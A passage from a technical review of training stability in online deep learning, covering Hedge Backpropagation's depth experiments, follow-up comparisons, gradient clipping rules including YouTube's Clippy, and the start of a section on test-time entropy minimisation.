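| 4 | 37.21 | 27.75 | 26.17 | 26.88 |
| 8 | 38.08 | 27.94 | 26.13 | 26.82 |
| 16 | 45.50 | 28.31 | 26.42 | 27.31 |

About 53% of the Higgs collisions are positive examples, so a model that always predicts positive is wrong on about 47%. After 25,000 examples, the 16-layer network was barely better than such a model. It caught up later, but the deeper networks started slowly and never gained much of an advantage. Between 60% and 80% of the way through the stream, the eight-layer network beat the four-layer one by only 0.04 points.

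Beyond 16 layers, the harm from added depth is no longer temporary. In the 2017 version, a 20-layer network erred on 28.7% of the whole stream and a 30-layer network on 47.7%. A linear model erred on 36.2%, so the 30-layer network learned essentially nothing from five million examples.

### How Hedge Backpropagation works

The method trains classifiers at every depth at once and lets their past performance decide how much each one counts. In each round:

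1. Every hidden layer l feeds its own classifier, which outputs a probability for each class, f_l.
2. The network predicts the weighted average F = α_1 f_1 + α_2 f_2 + … + α_L f_L. The classifier weights α are equal at the start and always add up to 1.
3. The label arrives, and the system computes a separate loss ℓ_l for each classifier.
4. Each classifier takes a gradient step on its own loss, multiplied by its α. Each hidden layer's matrix W_l takes a step on the weighted sum of the losses of all classifiers at or above it:

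   change in W_l = −η × (α_l × gradient of ℓ_l + α_(l+1) × gradient of ℓ_(l+1) + … + α_L × gradient of ℓ_L)

5. Each classifier weight shrinks according to its loss: α_l becomes α_l × β^(ℓ_l), with β = 0.99.
6. Any classifier weight below s/L rises to that minimum, with s = 0.2, and the system rescales all of them to add up to 1.

Step 5 comes from Hedge, a 1997 algorithm by Freund and Schapire for combining the advice of several experts.

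The 20-layer network in the experiments had 19 hidden layers and therefore 19 classifiers. If one of them has an average loss of 0.3 and the other 18 average 0.6, the better classifier has about 4.5 times the weight of each of the others after 500 rounds. At around round 1,440, each of the others reaches the minimum weight of 0.2/19, or about 1% of the total. From then on, the better classifier holds about 81% of the weight and the others share 19%. Without the minimum, the better classifier would have about 416 times the weight of each of the others after 2,000 rounds, leaving each of them with 0.2% of the total.

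The minimum matters most after a drift. Without it, the ratio after 100,000 rounds would be about 10^131. If a drift then made another classifier better by the same margin, that classifier would take another 100,000 rounds to catch up. With the minimum, it takes about 1,440 rounds.

The minimum weight weakens the method's guarantee. Sahoo and colleagues cite a theorem that Hedge's total loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most √(T ln N), for T rounds and N experts. For five million rounds and 19 classifiers, that is less than 0.001 per round. In the example above, the weighted average loss settles at 0.357 instead of 0.3, a gap of 0.057 per round, so the theorem can't apply once the minimum is in force. The theorem also compares the method only with the classifiers inside the same network. If all of them learn badly, matching the best one still gives poor predictions.

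### Where the learning signal goes

Suppose each layer halves the gradient on its way back. In a plain network with 19 hidden layers, the gradient passes through 18 others before reaching the first, where it arrives at about four millionths of its original size. In the hedged network at the start of training, the first classifier's gradient reaches the first layer directly with a weight of 1/19, the second classifier's arrives at half that size, and so on. If these gradients point in the same direction, they add up to about 0.1, roughly 28,000 times as much as in the plain network.

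The last hidden layer gets a smaller gradient than it would in a plain network. Only one classifier depends on it, so its entire gradient is scaled by that classifier's weight, which is about 5% at the start and 1% at the minimum. At the minimum, a step size of 0.01 has the effect of a step size of 0.0001. Hedging therefore protects the early layers from a vanishing gradient partly by giving the deep layers a small one.

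Deep classifiers start badly, lose weight, and then learn more slowly, which can lower their weight further. Sahoo and colleagues added the minimum weight for this reason, but it gives little protection. When one classifier is far ahead, all the layers above it together train on at most about 20% of the total weight.

On Higgs, the shallowest classifier had most of the weight during the first 0.5% of the stream. Most of the weight moved to classifiers with four or five layers by 10–15% of the stream, and to those with five to seven layers by 60–80%. The very deep classifiers got little weight at that stage, so the 20-layer hedged network worked mostly as a network of five to seven layers.

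### What hedging gained

In the 2017 version, the hedged network misclassified 26.2% of Higgs examples at both 20 and 30 layers, while the plain networks misclassified 28.7% at 20 layers and 47.7% at 30. Because the weight stayed on the shallower classifiers, this is good evidence that unnecessary layers do little harm in a hedged network, but not that hedging makes those layers learn.

The 2018 version allows a fairer comparison, with the best plain network of 2 to 16 layers on each stream (error in %):

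| Stream | Best plain network, 2–16 layers | Plain, 20 layers | Momentum, 20 layers | Hedged, 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs | 26.79 | 29.27 | 27.13 | 26.18 |
| Susy | 20.14 | 20.61 | 20.09 | 20.03 |
| Infinite MNIST | 1.93 | 2.62 | 2.80 | 1.56 |
| Synthetic, no drift | 39.19 | 46.37 | 39.69 | 38.96 |
| Synthetic, first drift stream | 41.12 | 48.37 | 42.83 | 40.82 |
| Synthetic, second drift stream | 37.05 | 48.69 | 38.39 | 36.72 |

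The hedged network did best on all six streams, but it beat the best plain network by only 0.1 to 0.6 points. On the digits, it still made about a fifth fewer errors. Its main benefit is that it protects against choosing the wrong depth, since a team would learn which plain network was best only after the stream had ended.

### Networks that were probably guessing

In the 2017 version, the plain 20-layer network and the 20-layer Highway network oddly had the same error rates on the two drift streams, 49.28% on the first and 49.25% on the second. A Highway network is an older relative of the skip-connection design, with learned gates that control how much of its input each layer passes on unchanged.

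Two different networks that had each learned something would be unlikely to have error rates this close. To match to four digits on 4.5 million examples, their error counts, each above two million, must be within about 450 of each other, and this happened twice. Most likely, both networks collapsed to always predicting the more common class, which would make their error rate equal to the share of the rarer class.

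Sahoo and colleagues don't report the class balance, so readers can't confirm this from the paper, but results in the 2018 version support it. The Highway network again scored 49.28% on the first drift stream, with a standard deviation of 0.000, and the plain network's standard deviation on the second stream was also 0.000. Separate runs that had learned anything would differ a little. The plain network's error on the second stream fits less well, because it moved from 49.25% to 48.69% between versions. However, the shallower plain networks also improved there by 0.6 points or more, so the stream itself may have changed.

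Drift probably didn't cause the collapse. The plain 20-layer network also did badly on the synthetic stream without drift, at 46.37% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. On the first drift stream its standard deviation was 1.8 points, which suggests that some runs learned and others got stuck, depending on their random starting weights. The 30-layer network's 47.67% on Higgs also looks like the result of a constant guess.

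### Is a vanishing gradient the cause?

Sahoo and colleagues blame vanishing gradients, saddle points (flat places in the loss surface that aren't minima), and diminishing feature reuse, in which many untrained layers wash out useful information in the input before it reaches the top. Neither version reports a gradient norm for any layer, so the experiments don't show which of these explanations are right. They also don't rule out an early explosion that left the ReLU units stuck at zero, which would also produce a constant answer.

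Lian, Atwood and colleagues (2022) saw a similar failure in *Online Deep Learning from Doubly-Streaming Data*. They trained networks of several depths in one pass on a task made from a standard set of small photographs, and the 10-layer network did not converge. They suggest diminishing feature reuse as a possible cause but don't test that either.

Momentum adds up successive gradients, so a weak signal that keeps pointing the same way can build up. With momentum, the 20-layer network closed about two thirds of its gap to the hedged network on Higgs, and most of the gap on the second drift stream. This is consistent with gradients that are very small but not zero, although momentum may also have helped the network leave saddle points.

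The starting weights are another possible cause. Sahoo and colleagues wrote their code with the Keras library and don't say how they initialised the networks. Keras's default initialisation makes a ReLU layer halve the average squared signal, both forwards and backwards. Layers near the input then lose most of their gradient on the way back, and layers near the output receive inputs that have already shrunk. By this calculation, every hidden layer's gradient is about 700 times too small with 19 hidden layers and about 23,000 times too small with 29. The constant offset in the output layer would still learn normally, so the network would learn little beyond which class is more common, which is what the results look like. If this is what happened, Sahoo and colleagues were right about vanishing gradients, but doubling the variance of the starting weights would have been a much simpler fix than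 using 19 classifiers.

The most useful missing comparison is an ordinary network with skip connections and normalisation layers. Figliolia and Millidge write that skip connections prevent vanishing and exploding gradients at initialisation, which is probably when the 20-layer networks got stuck. The Highway network is only a partial substitute because, if its gates start half open, the signal that skips the layers halves at each one. Sahoo and colleagues argue that networks with skip connections do badly early in a stream because they predict from the deepest layer, which takes a long time to learn. This is plausible, but it's much less clear that the problem would last over five million examples.

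### Does hedging help against explosions?

Hedging reduces an exploding gradient somewhat, but the gradient still grows exponentially with depth. Suppose each layer multiplies the backward signal by 1.5 instead of halving it. In a plain network with 19 hidden layers, the first layer's gradient is then about 1,480 times the signal at the top. Hedging cuts this to about 230 times if the classifiers have equal weights, and to about 47 times if the first classifier dominates and the rest have the minimum weight. Eight or nine more layers would cancel even the larger reduction.

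The method also responds late and slowly. It updates the network in step 4 and changes the classifier weights only in step 5, so an extreme example damages the network before hedging can respond. With losses between 0 and 1, as the algorithm assumes, one round can cut a classifier's weight by at most 1%, and halving it relative to a perfect classifier takes at least 69 rounds. By comparison, the linear unit in the theory section crashed in under 100 updates after its inputs doubled. Sahoo and colleagues train with cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, and don't say how they fit it into that range. Without a cap, a loss of 100 would cut a classifier's weight by 63% in one round, but only after the bad update.

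Users do get some protection. Each classifier outputs probabilities, so a deep classifier that has diverged but still gives finite numbers can shift the prediction by only about one percentage point when its weight is 1%. This fails in two situations:

- If the classifier outputs "not a number", the whole average becomes "not a number" as well. The minimum weight guarantees that every classifier is always in the average.
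- Its gradient also flows into the layers below, which the healthy classifiers share, so a large enough gradient can damage those too.

The experiments give at most a hint of instability. On the digits, the plain 8-layer network had an average error of 3.19%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The 4-layer and 16-layer networks averaged 1.93% and 2.22%, with standard deviations below 0.1. At least one 8-layer run must have gone badly wrong, but the final error doesn't show whether its loss diverged. The hedged network's standard deviation was only 0.02. Sahoo and colleagues report no attempt to make a hedged network diverge.

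### Extensions and head-to-head tests

Several groups have built on the method. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Online Deep Learning based on Auto-Encoder*, attach a classifier to every layer of a network that also learns to reconstruct its input, and adjust each classifier's weight by the same multiplicative rule. Reconstruction gives the layers a second learning signal that doesn't depend on any classifier's weight. Lian and colleagues use hedged depth for streams whose inputs change, as when a factory replaces its sensors.

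*Aux-Drop* (2023) deals with inputs that are sometimes missing by switching off the units tied to them. Its design works on both plain and hedged networks, which makes it a useful test of hedging itself. Valkanas, Oreshkin and Coates (2024), in *MODL*, ran both versions 20 times on four small streams and counted the errors:

| Stream | Examples | Hedged | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 306.6 ± 9.1 | 327.0 ± 45.8 |
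| svmguide3 (synthetic) | 1,243 | 296.9 ± 1.3 | 296.6 ± 0.6 |
| Telescope images | 19,020 | 5,607 ± 235 | 5,477 ± 299 |
| Census incomes | 32,561 | 6,700 ± 125 | 7,262 ± 284 |

Hedging was clearly better only on the census data. In the credit data, 300 of the 1,000 cases are bad risks, so always answering "good" makes 300 errors, and neither version made fewer. But the hedged runs varied much less on these data, which again suggests that hedging is most useful for protecting against bad runs.

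The census data can mislead in the same way. *Hedging Is Not All You Need* (Buckchash, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) lists results for a version of the stream in which the set of available inputs changes over time. The hedged network made 7,851 errors and the plain one 7,849. Always answering "low income" would give 7,841 errors, the number of people with high incomes in the data, so both networks had probably learned to give that answer nearly every time. Results like these can't show whether hedging prevents anything unless the paper also reports the score of a constant guess.

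Buckchash and colleagues also argue that hedging is a special case of a network with weighted skip connections, because both output a weighted sum over layers. The match is only approximate, since hedging also gives every classifier its own loss. But if the argument is even roughly right, a network with skip connections is the natural baseline for hedging, and Sahoo and colleagues did not include one in their comparison. Buckchash and colleagues replaced hedging with self-attention, in which a network learns which inputs to weigh against each other, and got mixed results. On the telescope data, their model made about 6,390 errors, compared with roughly 5,380 for plain Aux-Drop.

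According to *EANet* (2023), a paper on online trajectory prediction, hedging has no discernible effect unless engineers adjust its settings by hand for each scene or data distribution. This is another weakness in a method meant to avoid choosing the network's depth in advance.

### Cheaper and better alternatives

Valkanas and colleagues showed in the first version of their paper that common implementations of hedging waste most of their computing time because they run a separate backward pass for every classifier. A network with 20 layers then needs 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 layer computations per example. The gradient of a weighted sum of losses equals the weighted sum of the gradients, so a single backward pass through the 20 layers is enough if the weighted losses are added up first. On Higgs this cut training from 54–63 hours to about 9, with practically the same error.

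The published version, which appeared at AISTATS in 2025, drops hedging. It adds up the raw scores of three models that train side by side: a logistic regression that learns from an approximate update formula instead of backpropagation, a plain network with three hidden layers, and a deep network with skip connections. On a million Higgs examples with 99% of the inputs available, the combination had an error rate of 36.6%, against 39.2% for hedged Aux-Drop. These Higgs figures aren't comparable with the 26.2% above, because the stream was a fifth as long and left out seven of the 28 inputs. On a million digits, the error rates were 3.8% and 8.2%, respectively.

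On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, the combination misclassified 66.1% of images and hedged Aux-Drop misclassified 88.9%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. Valkanas and colleagues explain that the hedged network has to learn its classifiers and their weighting at the same time, and that 50,000 examples are too few for this. Sahoo and colleagues had warned that their method suits long streams better than image tasks with many classes and few examples of each.

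These comparisons don't isolate the effect of hedging, since the new system differs from the old one in several ways. One of Valkanas and colleagues' tests also suggests that skip connections are not enough to make a deep network learn quickly. On the million Higgs examples, the logistic regression and the deep network together made about 447,000 errors, the logistic regression and the three-layer network made 387,000, and all three made 366,000. The deep network was useful only when combined with a faster learner. It also has an unusual design for handling missing inputs, so it doesn't represent ordinary networks with skip connections well.

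Valkanas and colleagues also tried weighting the three models by their recent accuracy, which is similar to hedging. On Higgs, with half of the inputs available, this made 442,800 errors, compared with 422,700 from adding the scores. On the telescope data, weighting made fewer errors than adding, 4,720 against 5,226. Their system has no theoretical bound on its errors, and they tested it only on labelled data.

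*OLC-WA* (2025) proposes using classical online classifiers for streams instead of deep networks, because deep models often need far more data than shallow ones to converge. The classical methods are also simpler and need less computation. Judging by the Higgs results, this advice seems right for the first tens of thousands of examples. After a few million, the linear model's error was 36.2%, compared with 26.9% for a plain four-layer network.

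## Experiments on YouTube data: gradient clipping

Hedge Backpropagation changes its weighting only after an update, so it can't stop a single bad update. Gradient clipping acts between backpropagation and the weight change, shrinking the gradient or the planned update if it is too large. Tang and colleagues tested clipping in detail on production data from YouTube, comparing three existing rules with a new one of their own.

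### Limiting the length of the gradient

Tomas Mikolov's doctoral thesis of 2012 describes capping each entry of the gradient separately. Pascanu and colleagues, Mikolov among them, presented the now standard version at a conference in 2013. It caps the length of the whole gradient vector g at a threshold λ:

if ‖g‖ > λ, replace g with λ × g / ‖g‖.

Clipping by norm with λ = 1 scales the gradient (10, 1) to roughly (0.995, 0.1) without changing its direction. Capping each entry at 1 would give (1, 1), which changes the direction.

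Pascanu and colleagues got the idea for clipping by plotting how the loss of a single-unit recurrent network varied with its weights. The network had to reach a target value after 50 steps, and the loss surface has a steep wall. An ordinary gradient step taken at the wall moves the weights far away, while a short step in the same direction lands in the smooth region next to it. On next-character prediction in text, clipping lowered the test error from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character. It did not help with vanishing gradients. For example, when the network had to remember the order of two symbols, it failed on sequences longer than 20 with or without clipping.

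The linear unit from the theory section illustrates what clipping does. It had learned w = 2.01 where the right value was 2, its step size was 0.1, and it crashed in under 100 updates after its inputs doubled from 3 to 6. With λ = 1, no update can move w by more than 0.1. The first two updates are too small to trigger clipping and take w to 1.974 and then 2.068. After that, w alternates between about 1.968 and 2.068 forever. For an input of 6, where the right answer is 12, the unit's predictions are off by 0.19 and 0.41 in turn. The unit is still past its stability limit, but its errors stay below 4% and it doesn't crash.

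### Limits that depend on the weights

Choosing λ is difficult. Pascanu and colleagues suggest looking at the average gradient norm over many updates, and they found that training wasn't very sensitive to the choice for a given task and model size. Brock, De and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, found training "extremely sensitive" to λ and had to retune it whenever they changed the network's depth, the batch size or the step size. The two findings are compatible, because only Brock and colleagues changed the training setup. An online model is probably closer to their case, since its usual gradient size can drift with the data even if engineers change nothing.

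Their answer, adaptive gradient clipping, compares the gradient with the weights it is about to change. For each unit in a layer, let W be its incoming weights and G their gradient:

if ‖G‖ > λ × max(‖W‖, 0.001), shrink G until ‖G‖ equals that limit.

Without the 0.001, units that start with zero weights could not learn. For batches of 4,096 images, Brock and colleagues used λ = 0.01 and a step size of 1.6, so a plain gradient step could change a unit's weights by at most 1.6% of their length. Larger batches needed a smaller λ, and leaving the network's last layer unclipped always worked better.

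LAMB goes further and discards the gradient's size altogether. You, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning*, designed it to train the language model BERT with batches of more than 32,000 examples, which took 76 minutes. For each layer, it takes the update r that Adam would make and rescales it (leaving out a small term that pulls weights towards zero):

change in the layer's weights = −η × ‖w‖ × r / ‖r‖.

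LAMB always changes a layer's weights w by a vector of length η‖w‖, whether the gradient is a thousand times too large or too small. It therefore remedies both exploding and vanishing gradients, as You and colleagues point out. But it also keeps changing the weights by the same proportion when the layer has nothing left to learn and its gradient is mostly noise. This matters less with huge batches, where the direction of the gradient is reliable.

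### What made YouTube's models diverge

YouTube's ranking model scores a few hundred candidate videos for each user. It predicts several things about each video, and these prediction tasks share layers in the middle of the network. The model trains with Adagrad and a large step size.

Tang and colleagues sum up the cause of divergence as "step size being too large when loss curvature is steep", which is the stability limit of 2/η in words. They name several triggers:

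- The data change. The model has hundreds to thousands of inputs, and their distributions keep shifting.
- Engineers enlarge the model or make it more complex.
- Engineers add inputs or tasks. A bad prediction on one task sends a bad gradient into the shared layers, the other tasks then start to predict badly too, and the trouble feeds on itself.
- Engineers raise the step size so that the model learns faster.

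To test some of this, they took their largest test model, removed all safeguards, lowered the step size to 0.4 times its normal value so that training was only just unstable, and changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 |
| Smaller model | 1 of 3 |
| Without the layers that multiply inputs together | 2 of 3 |
| Fewer inputs | 2 of 3 |
| One task fewer | 2 of 3 |
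| Two tasks fewer | 0 of 3 |

There were very few runs because, according to the paper, each was too expensive to do more. If removing two tasks made no difference, all three of those runs would survive by luck about once in 56 tries, so that result is fairly convincing. For the other rows, luck alone would produce the survivors 11% to 38% of the time.

None of these runs tests the first trigger, so the support for it is indirect. To smooth the changes in the data, the engineers drew batches from a wider time window, which made divergence less of a problem until the model grew more complex. A slower warm-up also helped only temporarily.

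### From healthy to useless in 200 steps

The YouTube model that broke down shortly after step 198,700 was training without any clipping. Tang and colleagues published the state of its top shared layer at three moments:

| Step | Loss and AUC | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| 198,700 | Loss falling, AUC rising | Steady |
| 198,800 | Loss starting to rise, AUC slightly down | Far above its usual value |
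| 198,900 | Loss very high, AUC 0.5 | Close to zero |

The whole episode spanned around 13 million examples, at about 65,000 per batch. The drop in AUC was hard to notice at the midpoint.

According to Tang and colleagues, the gradient in the last row is tiny because the layer's values had ended up where the activation function is flat. A single large update can cause this. Suppose a ReLU unit's weights are all about 0.02 and its inputs come from another ReLU layer, so none are negative. Adagrad limits the change in each weight to η, but if η is 0.1, one extreme gradient can still move every weight to about −0.08. If the unit's bias isn't positive, the unit then outputs zero for every possible input. Its slope is also zero, so no gradient reaches its weights or passes through it to the layers below.

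Good data can't repair this, because any repair would have to come through the gradient. If a whole shared layer is in this state, the task layers above it get the same input for every video, so each task gives every video the same score. A constant score can't separate clicks from non-clicks, so the AUC is 0.5.

Adagrad probably makes recovery even harder, although Tang and colleagues don't measure this. The gradient spike stays in its sum of squared gradients and shrinks later updates, so even units that still have some slope hardly change.

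The record covers one run at three moments. The loss and the gradient norm both changed between the same two moments, so the record can't show which changed first. It also doesn't identify the data that triggered the episode.

### Why the norm barely reacted

Tang and colleagues then calculated how much each clipping rule would have shrunk the update at step 198,800, using the thresholds that had worked best in a search (0.1 for norm clipping and 0.001 for adaptive clipping). Both rules would have shrunk it, but about a hundred times less than a rule based on the largest change in any single weight relative to that weight's size. In the output layer of one task, neither norm clipping nor adaptive clipping would have shrunk the update.

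Their explanation is that a norm averages over too many numbers. If 10,000 gradient entries all equal 1, their norm is 100. If one entry then grows 100-fold, the norm rises only 41%, to √(9,999 + 10,000), or about 141. With the threshold at twice the usual norm, clipping starts only when that entry has grown 173-fold. If it grows 1,000-fold, clipping cuts it to 199 times its usual size and also cuts the other 9,999 entries to a fifth of theirs. The problem is worse in wider layers. The larger test models had layers of 4,096 units, and a matrix between two such layers has about 16.8 million weights. There, one entry growing 100-fold raises the norm by 0.03%.

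The gradient can also be the wrong thing to measure, because it doesn't determine the size of an update on its own. Under Adagrad, a gradient of 1 moves a weight by about 0.01η if its past squared gradients add up to 10,000, and by about 0.7η if they add up to 1. Weights attached to a rare input are like the second case, so the same gradient moves them about 70 times as far.

Tang and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis. The recorded figures fit it, since the largest ratio of update to weight rose much more sharply than the norm. But they didn't publish the individual entries, so readers can't check how many weights were responsible.

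### One step of Clippy

The new rule, Clippy, limits the update instead of the gradient and checks every weight. With Adagrad, r = g / √G, where G is the sum of squared gradients. Clippy then computes one factor σ for each layer:

σ = the smallest value of (λ_rel × |w| + λ_abs) / (η × |r|) in the layer, or 1 if that is smaller

change in each weight = −η × σ × r

No weight can therefore move by more than λ_rel times its size plus λ_abs. Tang and colleagues set λ_rel = 0.5 and λ_abs = 0.01. The λ_abs term is for weights at or near zero, which could otherwise hardly move.

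Here is one step for a layer with three weights and η = 0.1:

| Weight | Value | G before the step | Gradient | Planned change | Allowed change | Allowed ÷ planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 11 |
| B | 0.04 | 9 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.375 |
| C | 0 | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The smallest ratio is 0.375, so σ = 0.375 and all three changes are multiplied by σ. Weight A goes from 0.20 to about 0.196, B from 0.04 to 0.01, and C from 0 to −0.0075. Without clipping, B would have gone to −0.04 and changed sign.

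Clipping shrank weight A's update, though weight A was well within its limit, because all the weights in a layer share one scaling factor. Sharing the factor preserves the direction of the layer's update, but in a layer of millions of weights, a single outlier determines how much every weight's update shrinks.

In the example, only weights smaller than 0.18 can trigger Clippy. Adagrad already limits every change to η, which is 0.1 here, and Clippy allows weights of 0.18 or more to change by at least that much. This fits what Tang and colleagues saw in training, where Clippy clipped most in the bottom layers, which usually have smaller weights. They consider this useful because a small change near the input can have a large effect on the output.

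The released code's default settings differ from those in the experiments, so they are worth checking before use. According to TensorFlow's documentation, the defaults are λ_rel = 0.1 and λ_abs = 0.0000001. With those values, weight C could move by only a ten-millionth, which would reduce the whole layer's clipping factor to about 0.000005. By default, the code also leaves the current gradient out of G when it computes the step. Adagrad then no longer limits each weight's step to η, so only clipping limits it. An optional setting also clips what is added to G, so that an outlier doesn't permanently slow the layer's learning.

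### The comparison

Tang and colleagues tested the rules on three simplified versions of the ranking model. The small one had two shared layers of 512 units, the large one had four of 4,096, and the largest added layers that multiply input features together, followed by layer normalisation. Each model trained on several days of YouTube data in order, and its score came from the final day, which it hadn't trained on. Every rule ran at the normal step size and at double that. For the better of the two, they repeated the run three times with different random seeds. The AUC figures are in percent, with standard deviations:

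| Model | Weights, without embeddings | No clipping | Norm clipping | Adaptive clipping | LAMB | Clippy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.5 million | diverged | 71.68 ± 0.13 | 71.73 ± 0.00 | 71.56 ± 0.01 | 71.79 ± 0.00 |
| Large | 57 million | diverged | 72.07 ± 0.05 | 72.09 ± 0.02 | 72.01 ± 0.09 | 72.16 ± 0.02 |
| Largest | 68 million | diverged | 72.27 ± 0.03 | 72.06 ± 0.08 | 72.05 ± 0.11 | 72.37 ± 0.01 |

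The clearest result is in the "no clipping" column, where the model diverged at every size. A much lower step size could prevent this, but the results were then poor.

The differences between the rules are smaller. On the largest model, Clippy beat norm clipping by 0.10 points, which is several times the variation between seeds and about what YouTube considers a very significant gain. Clippy was also the only rule that did best at the doubled step size on all three models. Norm clipping diverged at that step size on the largest model, and Tang and colleagues report in their slides that it had trouble recovering from micro-divergences. LAMB never diverged at the normal step size but learned slowly, which they attribute to its tiny updates while the weights are still small.

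The comparison may slightly favour Clippy. Norm clipping got only three candidate thresholds, each ten times the next, and a rule so sensitive to its threshold might do better with a finer search. Tang and colleagues also had no reliable way to measure stability, so they used the score as a stand-in, assuming that a more stable model can use larger steps and ends up more accurate. They did not count how often each rule prevented a divergence.

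They also tried Clippy on English-to-German translation, which uses a fixed dataset. Plain Adagrad diverged at a step size of 0.3, while Adagrad with Clippy did not diverge at any step size up to 30, though in a few earlier trials it started to diverge slowly and then recovered. Its best error rate was 33.4%, better than plain Adagrad's 36.9% but worse than the 31.6% of AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

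The YouTube experiments leave out several things that matter for a model in use:

- The test model had about 200 of the production model's 500 inputs and about half of its ten tasks.
- The data were a replay of past logs. The model's predictions didn't affect what users saw next, so a bad update couldn't contaminate later training data.
- The rules applied only to the ordinary layers, and the embeddings stayed unclipped.
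- There is no proof that training with Clippy converges. Tang and colleagues leave that to future work.

YouTube put Clippy into several of its production ranking models. The paper reports that this relieved them of recurring instability, but it doesn't give the number of divergences before and after.

### What clipping costs

A clipping threshold that protects a model from one shift can slow its adaptation to another. If the true relation for the earlier linear unit, with inputs of 3, a step size of 0.1 and λ = 1, changes from y = 2x to y = 5x, the gradient is large because the model is wrong. Without clipping, w is within 0.03 of its new value after two updates. With clipping, w moves by 0.1 at a time and needs 30. A corrupted label can produce a gradient with the same norm, so the norm can't be used to separate the two cases. Li and colleagues also suspect that clipping weakens useful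 signals in their recommender.

Clipping can also move the model towards the wrong answer, because it shrinks large gradients and leaves small ones unchanged. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a weight that 10% of examples pull towards −10 and the other 90% pull towards 0. The best compromise is −1. A threshold at the 90th percentile of recent gradient sizes has the advantage of adapting to a stream. But when the weight is near 0, that threshold equals the size of the majority's gradients, so clipping shrinks the minority's gradients to the same size and the weight settles at 0. This could matter a good deal in click prediction, where clicks are rare and produce the largest errors.

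Raising the clipping threshold reduces the problem. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) shows that if the noise has an upper limit and the threshold is large enough relative to that limit, the average clipped update still points downhill. If the noise has finite variance but no upper limit, training with a fixed threshold may stop some distance from the best weights.

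The effect of this bias can take a long time to show. Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026), in *Clipped or Unclipped?*, estimated click rates for 36 combinations of display position and item category from a public log of 12.4 million displayed items. The system that chose these items picked them at random but with very uneven probabilities, so they had to multiply rarely chosen cases by weights of up to 12,500, which produces occasional enormous gradients. They picked a clipping threshold on separate validation runs and then kept it fixed. The figures below divide the error with clipping by the error without it, using the 95th percentile across runs:

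| Training examples | Clipped error ÷ unclipped error |
|---|---|
| Length of the validation runs | 0.63 |
| 4.2 million | 0.79 |
| 33.6 million | 1.89 |

After 8.4 million examples, clipping was already worse. Early on, most of the error is noise, which clipping reduces. The noise averages out as the run gets longer, but the bias remains.

Clipping may keep helping a deployed model beyond the first few weeks. The experiment fits 36 numbers to a fixed target and averages the weights over the whole run, which averages out the noise. A network that follows changing data with a constant step size keeps forgetting old data, so its noise never averages out this way. Still, a short trial is weak evidence for a clipping threshold that will stay in place for months.

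### Heavy tails and moving targets

Clipping is most justified when gradients are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but still too common to ignore. In the worst cases, the variance is infinite. *Weak-$L^\alpha$ Noise, Strong Guarantees* (2026) summarises theory showing that clipped gradient descent still converges with high probability under such noise, while unclipped gradient descent may not.

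Clipping mostly helps with unlucky runs. When the noise is known only to have finite variance, Suvorikova and colleagues' error bounds grow with 1/√δ without clipping and √(ln(4/δ)) with clipping, where δ is the share of runs allowed to exceed the bound. If that share is one in a thousand, these factors are about 32 and 3, though other constants also differ. With better-behaved noise, the advantage shrinks as the run gets longer. For Gaussian noise on a simple parabola, they prove that any fixed clipping threshold makes the averaged result less precise. Clipping therefore makes more sense for a team trying to avoid rare failures than for one that wants the best average accuracy.

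The point at which gradients are clipped also matters. In a batch of 65,000, one corrupted example with a gradient 65,000 times the usual size can double the batch's average gradient, and clipping the average then shrinks the contribution of every normal example too. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (Nobile and Grohs, 2026) instead clips each example's gradient before averaging. On CIFAR-100, a fixed set of small photographs in 100 classes, this beat both standard clipping and no clipping, even counting the extra computing time. Clipping the gradients of small parts of a batch before adding them up also helped and added almost no computing time. The paper reports no test on a stream.

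Most of this theory assumes that the best weights don't change. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Aggarwal, 2026) lets them move and lets the noise have infinite variance, and finds that clipping isn't necessary for the best possible average result. Adagrad achieves that result without clipping if it restarts at the right intervals, which makes sense because its steps otherwise keep shrinking. The right interval is roughly the length of the stream divided by a measure of how far the best weights move. If that measure is 100 over a million rounds, Adagrad should restart every 10,000 rounds. Since the measure isn't known in advance, the algorithm runs about 20 copies with different intervals and weights them by their performance, much as Hedge does. By comparison, to use a clipped method that Yang and colleagues analysed in 2025, one must know in advance how heavy the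 tails are and how large the true gradients can get.

The result doesn't directly apply to a deployed network. It assumes a convex loss (one with no separate valleys) and weights that can't leave a region of known size, which already rules out an explosion. Running 20 copies of a large recommender would also take a lot of compute. The guarantee is for the average run. For the rare bad run, Aggarwal's bound grows as a power of 1/δ, and no algorithm can avoid that under the same noise assumptions.

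## Experiments on models that adapt to unlabelled test data

Clipping limits the size of an update but doesn't ensure that its direction is useful. A recommender gets that direction from clicks, which show whether its predictions were right, but many classifiers get no such feedback. For example, nobody labels the images when a car's camera is first used in fog. Test-time adaptation updates the classifier anyway, using a loss computed only from the classifier's own predictions. Researchers have recorded exploding gradients, vanishing gradients and collapse in these models, sometimes all in one run.

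### Learning from its own confidence

Tent, the 2020 method that many later ones build on, minimises entropy. For each image the classifier gives a probability p_c to every class c, and the entropy is

E = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + … + p_C ln p_C).

The entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln C, when all C classes are equally likely. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the maximum is about 6.9. Tent takes one gradient step on E per batch and changes only the scale and shift that each normalisation layer applies to its output. In a network with batch normalisation, it also recomputes the mean and standard deviation from each batch.

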